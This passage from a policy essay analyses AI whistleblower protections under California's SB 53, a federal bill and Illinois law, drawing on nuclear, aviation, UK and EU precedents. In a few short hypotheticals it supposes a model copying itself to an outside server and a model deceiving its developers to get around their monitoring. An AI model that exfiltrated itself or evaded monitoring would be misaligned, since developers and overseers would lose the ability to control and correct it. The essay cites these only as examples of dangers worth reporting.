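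In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to her individual statements. She had said that accidents had increased on a parkway that now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that this statement was protected because the harm had already happened, she had identified a cause, and her expertise made her belief about the cause reasonable. Her remark that she had asked for $8 million more was not protected, because a budget figure does not disclose a danger. She had also said that there were no longer enough officers to protect Washington's green spaces. Two Board members disagreed about whether this was protected, and the court didn't settle the point.

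In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board cancelled Chambers's dismissal six and a half years after it took effect.

The 2010 ruling also lists earlier cases that met the standard. Government Executive's *Legal Briefs* (1999) describes one that did not, and Courthouse News reported another that an appeals court revived. Together with Chambers's own statement, they give an idea of where the line falls:

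| Warning | Result |
|---|---|
| Parkway accidents have risen since patrols fell from four officers to two | Protected |
| Sandblasting made a worker cough up blood and exposes others | Protected |
| Body armour is designed for weaker mines than soldiers will face | Protected |
| Staff without safety training will oversee nuclear weapons transport | Allowed to proceed |
| A prison's suicide-watch procedures could lead to harm | Not protected, too speculative |

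The employees who won could point to an injury or to a gap between what was needed and what was in place. The body armour case is the most useful for AI. Its designer could identify a gap without waiting for a soldier to die, by comparing the threat he had been told to design for with the threat in the field. An evaluator can make a similar comparison if a company tests its safeguards against simple attacks but knows that users have stronger ones.

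### Dangers that have no precedent

The case closest to a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe is the Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017). Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Energy Department, objected when his supervisor considered ending funding for a satellite sensor that would detect nuclear explosions. He said the country might lose its ability to detect them. The Board accepted that this could affect public safety, but he had not shown how much harm would follow or how likely it was. The Board therefore saw only a possibility "at an undefined point in the future". The court agreed that his report was unprotected and called the matter a policy dispute.

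The ruling is weak authority because Standley had no lawyer and did not challenge the finding about likelihood, and the court marked its decision nonprecedential. Judges can still find it persuasive. A case index, Syfert's *Richard D. Herman v. Dep't of Just*, indicates that the same court cited it in 2024.

An AI engineer could easily end up in Standley's position. Nobody can use past cases to calculate how likely a model is to escape human control, because there are none on a catastrophic scale. The timing factor also counts against early warnings, even though they leave the most time to act.

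The likelihood factor causes a further problem if courts treat it as a separate requirement. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. That is 200 expected deaths, far worse than a few more accidents on a parkway. But a court could call the first danger "improbable" and deny protection to someone who reports it, while protecting someone who reports the accidents.

The Senate's own example is a good argument against reading the factors that way. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system will probably run for years without a disaster, yet Congress wanted to protect the engineer who reported it. Her warning was specific because she could name the system and its flaw. An AI engineer who shows which prompts defeat a model's safeguards does the same, even if nobody can estimate how many users will try them. But an engineer who says that more capable models will one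 day be uncontrollable has not identified anything an investigator could examine.

California's judges don't have to follow the Federal Circuit, and SB 53 gives them some basis for departing from it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and a small chance of mass deaths can be material. The federal bill uses the older phrase without defining it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) count the phrase's three decades of case law as an advantage. That case law does make the standard more predictable, but it would also bring in the rulings against Standley and the prison employee. Congress could add that a low probability of harm does not by itself rule out protection if the employee identifies how the harm would happen.

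### The company's response as part of the test

The federal bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, wording that Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law has. They object that an employee would need to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure as a response. The burden is a little lighter than they suggest, because the employee needs only to reasonably believe both.

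The wording causes the most trouble for an employee's first warning. Suppose an engineer discovers that a safeguard doesn't work and tells her manager the same day, and he fires her the next day. The company could argue that she had not reported a violation, because it had only just heard of the danger and had not yet failed to respond. The bill would then protect engineers who complain about being ignored but not those who raise a problem promptly.

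In return, the phrase filters out reports of dangers that the company is already fixing. This benefit is small, since a regulator could often close such a report after asking the company what it was doing. Gitau and colleagues are right that the phrase should be deleted.

### Numbers and lists of causes

Early drafts of SB 53 required a danger to threaten more than 100 people, and the final law lowered the threshold to more than 50. A numerical threshold excludes reports of small harms, such as a chatbot giving one user bad medical advice. It does little to exclude dishonest reports, because someone who wants protection can allege a larger disaster. An honest evaluator who estimates that a flaw threatens 40 people will lose protection by reporting that estimate. The requirement of reasonable cause limits exaggeration, but estimates of the death toll from a new kind of attack are too imprecise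 for a court to catch someone who has doubled theirs.

The deaths or damage must also come from a "single incident". LawAI points out that a model might threaten hundreds of people through separate channels at different times, and that an employee might then have no right to report it. Many product dangers are spread out in this way. If a drug killed one patient in each of 200 hospitals, for example, the deaths would not count as a single incident.

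SB 53's list of causes excludes more reports. The Institute for Law & AI imagines tests showing that a model gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Such an attack could kill hundreds, but explosives are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a person would direct it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative adds the example of a model that mismanages an electricity grid and causes more than $1 billion in damage.

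The list filters reports by subject, regardless of how good their evidence is. It excludes a well-documented warning about explosives, while a thinly supported one about a model escaping control still concerns a listed cause.

The act, as published by FindLaw, also excludes three kinds of risk. One is risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". This sensibly keeps out complaints that a model repeats a textbook, but a company could also argue that every step of a weapon recipe was already in print somewhere, even if the model had collected the steps and corrected the mistakes. Another is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

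The third exclusion covers risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, objects in Tech Policy Press that lawful atomic bomb tests in Nevada killed people.

### Who may report

Limiting protection to certain jobs can raise precision if it excludes people who know little about the danger. LawAI lists this as an advantage of SB 53, because employees whose jobs cover critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk. But the limit also excludes people who come across a danger by accident. An engineer who maintains a company's computers might notice that a model has copied itself to an outside server, even though her job has nothing to do with safety.

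Such a limit can remove many claims, as happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gitau and colleagues recount that Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the act's whistleblower section, protested that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led it to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In many of them, the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the public company, which has no bearing on whether the worker had seen fraud. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered contractors' employees.

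Protection for outside evaluators, who test AI companies' models before release, has a similar gap. An evaluator may learn that a company has reported only its flattering results. The federal bill, as introduced, covers contractors and former workers, but an evaluator usually works for a separate organisation that has an agreement with the developer. Access is a better guide than a job description to who might know something. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone given access by a developer, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information.

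SB 53 also limits reports by employer, because it applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI could name only two that were publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI. A specialised biology model trained with far less computing power could be just as dangerous, but its developer's staff would have no protection under the act.

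### How Britain narrowed a broad law

Britain started with a much broader law and then tried to exclude one kind of report. Its Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protected workers who reasonably believed that their information tended to show wrongdoing, including a breach of "any legal obligation". Despite the act's name, the report did not have to concern the public.

In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2002), a worker had complained that his employer left him without proper supervision while he used a floor-buffing machine. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer's breach of a worker's own contract was a breach of a legal obligation. His complaint partly concerned safety, but the reasoning applied equally to disputes over holidays or bonuses. Workers had good reason to present such disputes as whistleblowing, because an ordinary unfair dismissal claim required a minimum period of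 service and had a cap on compensation, and a whistleblowing claim had neither.

In 2013, Parliament in effect replaced a test of the worker's motive with a test of what the report was about. A worker now also has to reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Good faith is no longer a condition of protection, though a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25% if the worker acted in bad faith. Under the old requirement, people had lost protection for reports they reasonably believed. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal ruled against a woman who had accused her manager of fraud, because she had acted out of personal hostility.

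The Court of Appeal interpreted the new test in *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017). Nurmohamed, a senior manager at an estate agency, said the company had manipulated its accounts to reduce the commission it owed about 100 managers, including him. The court upheld a ruling that he was protected. It said tribunals should consider how many people the matter affects, how seriously it affects them, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who was responsible. The worker must reasonably believe the report serves the public, but that need not be the main reason for making it.

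A pay dispute therefore passed a test designed to exclude private contract disputes, because it involved enough people and an alleged deception. The test does exclude some claims. In *Ibrahim v HCA International* (2019), a hospital interpreter had complained about rumours that he had leaked patients' information. He lost because he had wanted to clear his name and had not been thinking of the public.

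Researchers cannot measure the reform's effect by counting claims, because the government began charging fees to bring tribunal claims in July 2013, a month after the reform took effect. Claims of all kinds then fell by about two thirds. The Supreme Court disturbed the figures again when it struck down the fees in July 2017, the month of the *Chesterton* ruling. Whistleblowers' tribunal claims are also complaints about retaliation, so their number would not show whether workers made fewer unfounded reports or stayed silent about real dangers.

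The federal AI bill has the weakness that Parliament tried to fix. It protects reports of "any violation of Federal law" that is related to AI or "committed during" its development. An engineer who complains about her own unpaid overtime could argue that the company broke federal wage law while developing AI. A public-interest test would exclude most such complaints. A list of covered laws on safety, security and fraud would also exclude them, and employees would find it easier to apply. SB 53's danger provision needs neither, because a risk of mass deaths always concerns the public.

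### Four reports under three laws

The table shows how SB 53, the federal bill and Illinois's general statute would apply to four reports, assuming that each law was in force and that the employee reported to someone the law allows.

| Report | SB 53 | Federal bill | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ignored a failed bioweapons test and released the model | Protected, if she is a covered employee | Probably protected | Protected |
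| The work is moving too fast | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not |
| A chatbot is sentient | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not |
| A research advance could threaten humanity | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |

In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, in-house testers find that a model can easily be tricked into giving very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. SB 53 lists such help as a cause of catastrophic risk, and the test results give the testers reasonable grounds to report. The company might argue that the help was below expert level or that the information was already public. Under the federal bill, it might argue that it responded appropriately by adding a filter, but that argument should fail if the testers had shown that the filter didn't work.

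**Unease about the pace of work.** An employee who writes that the company is moving too fast resembles the environmental official in the Senate's example. Even a good-faith standard probably wouldn't help her in Illinois, because she still has to believe in a specific danger. She could turn her unease into a protected report by adding facts, as Chambers did with the number of officers. For example, she could write that managers cut a biosecurity test from six weeks to one, and that the testers never reached the hardest questions. If the company's published framework promised the full test, she would also be reporting a violation of SB 53, which any employee may do. The federal bill has no equivalent, but Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would add one by protecting reports that a company broke its own safety rules. Luskin's example is OpenAI's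 rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. His job had included testing whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful speech. He had shown managers records of his conversations with it, and they had rejected his conclusion. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

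Few people doubted that Lemoine was sincere, so he would probably meet a good-faith standard. All three laws would still leave him unprotected, because they cover reports of danger to people and he was mainly worried about harm to the chatbot. They would not protect his disclosures to the press either. But he had also given a senator's office documents that he said were evidence of religious discrimination at Google. The federal bill might protect that disclosure as a report of a violation of federal law during AI development, although the alleged discrimination has nothing to do with AI safety.

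In November 2023 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had reportedly warned that a discovery could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. Some people at the company connected the warning with a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter. The facts are in dispute, and nobody can judge whether the researchers had good grounds for their warning without knowing what they wrote.

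If the letter said only that the advance brought dangerous AI closer, it would probably not meet the standards in SB 53 and the federal bill. The harm would be distant, and the researchers would have been asking the board to respond, not reporting that it had failed to. In Illinois, the result would depend on whether a court thought the researchers believed the danger was specific or only general.

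Suppose instead that the letter had included records of a model deceiving its developers to get around their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this. If the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, SB 53 would class it as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The company would have 15 days to tell the state. Any employee who reasonably believed the company had missed the deadline could report the violation, whether or not she worked on safety.

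In these four cases, whether the law requires good faith or reasonable belief makes little difference. The law filters out reports mainly by requiring a specific danger to people.

### The argument that SB 53 is too narrow

Many supporters of whistleblower protection think California's law filters out too many reports. Luskin thinks the qualifications make the law "all but unusable". LawAI notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person, and that no earlier whistleblower law has had a threshold like California's.

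Luskin's verdict goes too far, because any employee can report a violation of SB 53 without proving that a catastrophe is likely. The federal employees' statute and Sarbanes-Oxley both require a reasonable belief, contrary to Luskin's claim that requiring more than good faith departs from standard whistleblower law. LawAI considers the reasonable-belief standard friendly to whistleblowers.

The criticism is much stronger for dangers that break no rule. A report of such a danger qualifies only if the employee's job fits the law's description and the danger involves enough victims, a single incident and a listed cause. Each of these conditions can exclude a report that is specific, well supported and true.

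The AI Whistleblower Initiative accepts that officials don't want hundreds of reports about small risks, but it estimates that only hundreds or low thousands of people could make such reports. The earlier example had a group of about that size, 2,000 people, and the looser standard produced 50 reports a year, which an office with a few technical experts could check.

California could remove the minimum number of victims and the list of causes but keep the requirements of reasonable cause and a specific, substantial danger. The law would then protect the evaluator who feared for 40 people and the one who found that a model could plan bombings, but still not the employee who felt that work was moving too fast. The Attorney General would receive more reports about lesser dangers, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and would need staff who could assess them in addition to weapons and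 cyberattacks.

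## How intake rules and penalties filter reports

If California removed the minimum number of victims and the list of causes, the wording of its law would filter out fewer reports, and officials would have to sort more of them by hand. The nuclear regulator already accepts nearly every report and relies on its procedures to pick out the urgent ones.

### A report's path through the NRC

The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (Management Directive 8.8, 2024) sets out the procedures. Any NRC employee can receive a report, in person or by phone, email or letter, and the report can be anonymous. Staff apply no threshold to a concern that meets the agency's definition of an allegation, and the worker doesn't have to claim that anyone broke a rule. For example, a claim that managers discourage staff from raising problems qualifies, even though the NRC couldn't cite the company for it under any regulation.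 An AI regulator would need the same freedom to accept reports of dangers that don't break the law.

The definition screens out some reports. Those about ordinary workplace hazards go to OSHA. A problem the plant has already entered in its system for correcting faults doesn't qualify unless the worker can explain why the company has mishandled it or will. A nuclear worker who reports too early only loses the regulator's attention for a while, but an engineer could lose her protection under the similar requirement in the federal AI bill.

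Whoever takes the report should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days. The coordinator logs each concern separately, because one letter may describe a faulty valve, a forged record and a threat of dismissal, which call for different investigators. Within about 30 days the NRC sends the worker a letter restating the concerns, so she can correct any misunderstanding. It can't do this for someone who leaves no contact details. In 2024 the NRC received an anonymous claim that managers at Quad Cities discouraged reports, but it was too vague for staff to evaluate.

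A review board of at least three people then considers how much each concern matters for safety. It normally meets within 30 days of the report, or as soon as possible if the danger may be immediate. The board can order an inspection, a technical review or an investigation, or ask the company for information. Staff generally don't test whether a report is true until the board has met. The ranking therefore depends on what the worker wrote and what officials already know about the plant, so a serious danger can rank low if the worker describes it vaguely.

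The NRC tells its staff to ask the company for information whenever possible and appropriate, because the company is responsible for safety and has the records and equipment at hand. Unless the danger may be immediate, staff generally shouldn't ask if the request would expose the worker, compromise an investigation or go to the senior managers the worker has accused. The company must explain who investigated, how independent they were and why they interviewed as many people as they did. NRC staff should then check part of the answer themselves.

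Before closing a concern, NRC staff must decide whether it was valid or record that they had too little information to decide. A worker can be right about the facts and still have her concern marked unsubstantiated if the facts don't amount to a safety problem. She receives a letter explaining the result, and if she objects, the board must meet again. But for the most sensitive security concerns, the letter omits what the NRC found. An AI regulator would probably be just as guarded about a flaw in a model's safeguards, and the engineer who knew most about the flaw couldn't then spot a mistake in the investigation.

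### How the NRC missed the sleeping guards

In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to the NRC about Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He said that exhausted guards were napping on duty and waking one another to answer radio checks. He suggested watching the guard towers and the staging area, where guards wait between patrols. He also asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell the plant's owner, Exelon, about the letter.

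The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reported that an engineer who looked up the plant's history found three related allegations from 2005. None had been substantiated, and one had come from the same man. The engineer admitted this may have made him less sensitive to the new letter, and asked how many times the NRC should review the same unsubstantiated claims. The board decided there was no immediate danger and referred the matter to Exelon.

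The NRC's request left out the detail about guards waking one another and the suggestion to watch the staging area. Exelon's two investigators focused on the towers. They interviewed five managers and nine guards, and found nothing. An NRC inspector doubted that some of Exelon's checks could catch a sleeping guard, but he called the plant about the radio checks and accepted the answer. In August the NRC closed the case as unsubstantiated.

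In September a television reporter told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. The board met the same day and treated the matter as a potentially significant safety issue. A guard had filmed ten members of one team in the staging area on four occasions between March and August. Exelon had not interviewed anyone from that team.

How much an unsubstantiated report should count against a later report of the same problem depends on how good the investigation was. Suppose officials initially think it equally likely that guards do or don't sleep on duty, and that a visit catches sleeping guards only one time in five because their colleagues wake them. After three visits that find nothing, there is still about a 34% chance that the guards are sleeping. If each visit had a nine in ten chance of catching them, the figure would be about 0.1%. The three investigations at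 Peach Bottom were weak, so they should not have reassured anyone much.

The inspector general found that the regional office had not followed the NRC's own rules, because two of the three concerns accused Exelon's managers and should not have gone to the company. An internal NRC team, however, concluded in *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) that staff had followed the process for two of the concerns, and it doubted that further steps would have changed the result. That view has some support, since guards denied knowing of any inattentiveness even when NRC inspectors questioned them after the video appeared. But nobody called the security manager, who told the inspector general that he could have named guards who would confirm his account.

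POGO, which had asked the inspector general to look into the case, objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management failures. The directive in force in 2007 told staff to refer as many allegations as possible to companies, and POGO wanted the NRC to refer as few as possible. The 2024 version still favours asking the company, but when someone asks not to be contacted, staff must now explain to them why staying in touch would help. The board can have staff try again if the request came in writing, and in this case one call might have been enough.

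### Screens on retaliation complaints

OSHA is more selective than the NRC, but it screens retaliation complaints, not safety reports. In 2025 it opened a case for about 24% of the complaints it received. It won't investigate a complaint that lacks any of the basic elements of a retaliation case.

A dismissed complaint may still contain a true warning. AIR21 therefore requires the Labor Department to notify the FAA when an aviation worker complains, so the FAA can look into the aircraft even if the worker loses. Under a similar rule, the NRC opens its own review of the safety concern when it learns that a nuclear worker has complained to the Labor Department. The federal AI bill borrows AIR21's procedures, but no agency does for AI what the FAA does for aviation. Unless Congress named one, a warning in a dismissed complaint might never reach anyone able to assess it.

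The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates retaliation. It reports that it made 18 offers in 2024, that eight led to an agreement to mediate, and that about half of mediated cases have historically ended in a settlement. A settlement stops the retaliation investigation, but the NRC still evaluates the safety concern if the worker says the employer hasn't resolved it. An AI law should also keep the retaliation claim separate from the safety concern. Otherwise, a company could end an inquiry into a dangerous model by paying the engineer who reported it.

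Federal mining law has one of the lowest bars for getting a worker's job back during a case. The Labor Department must begin investigating a miner's retaliation complaint within 15 days. Unless the department finds the complaint was "frivolously brought", it can ask an independent commission to put the miner back to work until the case ends. If the employer contests this, a judge decides only whether the complaint is frivolous, not who is likely to win.

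This test removes baseless complaints but very little else. The engineer in the earlier example whose manager had never written down his criticisms would pass easily. Even the engineer with months of documented poor work might pass, because the company's records would matter mainly at the later stage. Someone who reported to keep a salary gets much of what she wanted from temporary reinstatement, even if she eventually loses. But reinstatement also lets an honest worker wait for a ruling instead of accepting a poor settlement.

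Mine operators sometimes agree to pay the miner to stay home during the case. That would suit an AI company, which may not want someone it has accused of misconduct near its model weights. For an engineer earning $400,000 a year, a nine-month case would cost the company $300,000 in salary. SB 53's stricter test for temporary relief, reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, seems a better balance for an industry with such high salaries and sensitive secrets.

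### Making whistleblowers pay to come forward

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower has to file a lawsuit, usually with a lawyer's help, and give the government her evidence. If the government declines to take over the case and she continues alone, a court can make her pay the defendant's legal fees if her claim is clearly frivolous. Casey and Niblett (2014) argue in *Noise Reduction* that these costs are useful because they deter people with weak information from suing.

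Casey and Niblett conclude that higher costs and lower rewards for whistleblowers can lead to better enforcement, because they discourage people with weak evidence from filing. Suppose a lawsuit costs the whistleblower $200,000 in fees and lost earnings, and winning brings a reward of $2 million. Suing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%, so someone with copies of false invoices would sue but someone with a vague suspicion would not. If both could send a free tip to an agency instead, both would, and officials would have to work out which tip was sound. Doubling the reward to $4 million would lower the threshold to 5% and bring in weaker cases.

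The argument holds only if whistleblowers know how good their own information is, and it doesn't establish how high the cost of suing should be. Dey and colleagues found that when court rulings raised the expected rewards, the additional lawsuits did not appear to be mostly worthless, so the cost may have been keeping out some good cases. The cost also doesn't guarantee that the government can keep up. Whistleblowers filed a record number of these lawsuits in 2024 while the Justice Department's investigative resources stayed mostly flat, according to Husch Blackwell's *Some FCA Whistles Are Louder Than Others*.

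Charging for AI safety reports would work badly because SB 53's protection, unlike a fraud reward, doesn't depend on the report's outcome. If the filing fee were $1,000, an engineer who expects to lose her $400,000-a-year job, and thinks a report gives her a 10% chance of keeping it for another year, would gladly pay, since she would gain $40,000 on average. The fee would sooner deter a colleague whose job is safe, because she would gain nothing for herself by reporting a real danger.

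### Bars for frivolous claims

The SEC can permanently bar someone from its reward programme for making three award claims that it finds frivolous or that have no plausible connection to the person's own tips. For example, someone might claim a share of one company's penalty when their only tip was about a different company. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people and barred only five.

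The rule doesn't cover tips, so a person could send the SEC thousands of worthless ones without breaking it, as long as they didn't keep applying for awards. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of the two people who sent 12,000 tips that year. Under a separate provision, anyone who knowingly lies to the SEC can't receive an award and can be prosecuted.

The SEC also reduces awards for people who wait too long to report, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. Such a rule could discourage self-protective reports without requiring anyone to investigate motive. An evaluator who waited months to report an alarming test result, until her manager began to criticise her work, would lose part of her reward. But honest people also delay, often because they are afraid, and the public is better off with a late warning than with none. SB 53 pays no rewards, so California could copy the rule only by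 reducing an employee's protection, which would give someone who had already waited too long a reason to stay silent.

A bar on people who send many unfounded reports would be worse still. At Peach Bottom, such a rule would have counted against the security manager just before he was right. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has a safer rule, based on what a report contains rather than who sent it. Member states can let authorities close a repeat report that has no meaningful new information about a matter they have already dealt with.

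### Penalties for lying

The directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and to provide compensation for the damage. Like SB 53, it uses a reasonable-belief standard, so an honest mistake should not lead to a penalty. Its preamble says that penalties must be proportionate to avoid discouraging whistleblowers. Germany's version extends liability for compensation to people who did not lie but were grossly negligent about the truth.

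SB 53 and the federal AI bill deny protection to liars but don't penalise them. Other laws punish some false reports. Anyone who lies to a federal agency about something material can go to prison for up to five years. In California, knowingly making a false report of a crime to the Attorney General is a misdemeanour, but this doesn't cover a false warning about a danger that breaks no law, because the warning doesn't accuse anyone of a crime.

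The economists Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo modelled penalties for false reports in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. In their model, rewards encourage both true and false reports, fines discourage false ones, and courts sometimes make mistakes. They concluded that rewards and fines have to rise together. Where employers retaliate severely, whistleblowers need larger rewards, so the law also needs tougher fines to deter liars. If courts are too inaccurate, no combination of rewards and fines works well.

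The AI laws don't offer rewards, but the chance to keep a job can be a similar incentive. Suppose a dishonest engineer would gain $300,000 from keeping her job, and a false report has a 20% chance of saving it. The lie is worth $60,000 to her on average. If there is a 30% chance that a court will prove she lied, a fine above $200,000 should deter her. An honest colleague risks the same fine if a court wrongly decides that she lied. If courts make this mistake with 2% of honest reporters, a $200,000 fine gives her an average loss of $4,000. If they make it with 15%, the average loss is $30,000, and she may decide to keep quiet.

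Penalties would work less well for predictions about AI, because an investigator could rarely prove that an engineer didn't believe her estimate of a risk. If the chance of proving a lie fell from 30% to 3%, the fine would have to exceed $2 million to deter her. Few engineers could pay that, and an honest one with a 1% chance of being wrongly fined would face an expected loss of $20,000.

Critics object that penalties frighten honest people who are unsure. In the earlier example, 2,000 AI employees sent 10 true reports and 40 unfounded ones. If four of the 40 were lies, a penalty that deterred all four liars and nobody else would raise precision only from 20% to 22%, because the other 36 were mistakes. If the penalty also deterred a fifth of the honest reporters, the regulator would receive eight true reports and about 29 mistaken ones. Precision would still be 22%, but two real dangers would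 go unreported.

The objection is therefore strong against heavy fines or penalties for carelessness, but weaker against a narrow penalty for forging evidence, which an unsure engineer has little reason to fear. A reporting form could reassure her further by asking how confident she is. If she believes there is a 30% chance that the safeguards have failed and writes that on the form, she hasn't lied, even if they turn out to be sound.

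### Where AI employees can report

SB 53's anonymous internal channel is somewhat like the NRC's requests to plant owners in that people who know the systems can check a warning quickly and clear up misunderstandings. An employee who reports a concern gets monthly updates, while the NRC normally sends one every 180 days, and any directors or officers she has accused don't see her report. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its answer. If the company's investigators interviewed the wrong team, as Exelon's did, the employee would have to notice the mistake and go to the Attorney General.

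The act does not set a deadline for the Attorney General to assess an employee's report, prescribe a method for ranking reports or require a reply. The office could adopt such rules without new legislation. No official figures on how it filters reports will be available until its first annual summary, due in 2027.

California's Office of Emergency Services runs a separate channel through which companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The act requires each report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. These requirements should discourage vague complaints and make the remaining reports easier to rank. However, an employee has reason to be careful about using this channel, because the office is not among the recipients listed in section 1107.1. If she reported a danger there that broke no law, the company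 could argue that the act didn't protect her.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can send them questions through the same encrypted system. Their answers could supply the details missing from a report like the one from Quad Cities, which was too vague to check.

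The tool is for suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, not for dangers in general. But the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so one that ignores a grave danger has probably committed a breach that can be reported. Under the act's timetable, the Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation applies to these reports from August 2026, and so do its penalties for knowingly false ones.

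The United States has no equivalent federal office. Under the federal bill, an engineer could report to any federal regulator, including one with no staff who could understand the report. The secure office that Bullock and Arnold proposed would be a better place to send reports if it hired technical experts and adopted intake rules like the NRC's.

Suppose an engineer tells such an office that a model failed a biological weapons test, that a manager ordered staff to delete the results, and that the company is about to dismiss her. The office should log these as three separate concerns. Its experts could assess the failed test within days, and the Labor Department could handle the threatened dismissal. Investigators should secure the records before anyone tells the company about the alleged deletion. If the office forwarded her letter to the company for comment first, the manager might have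 time to finish deleting the evidence.
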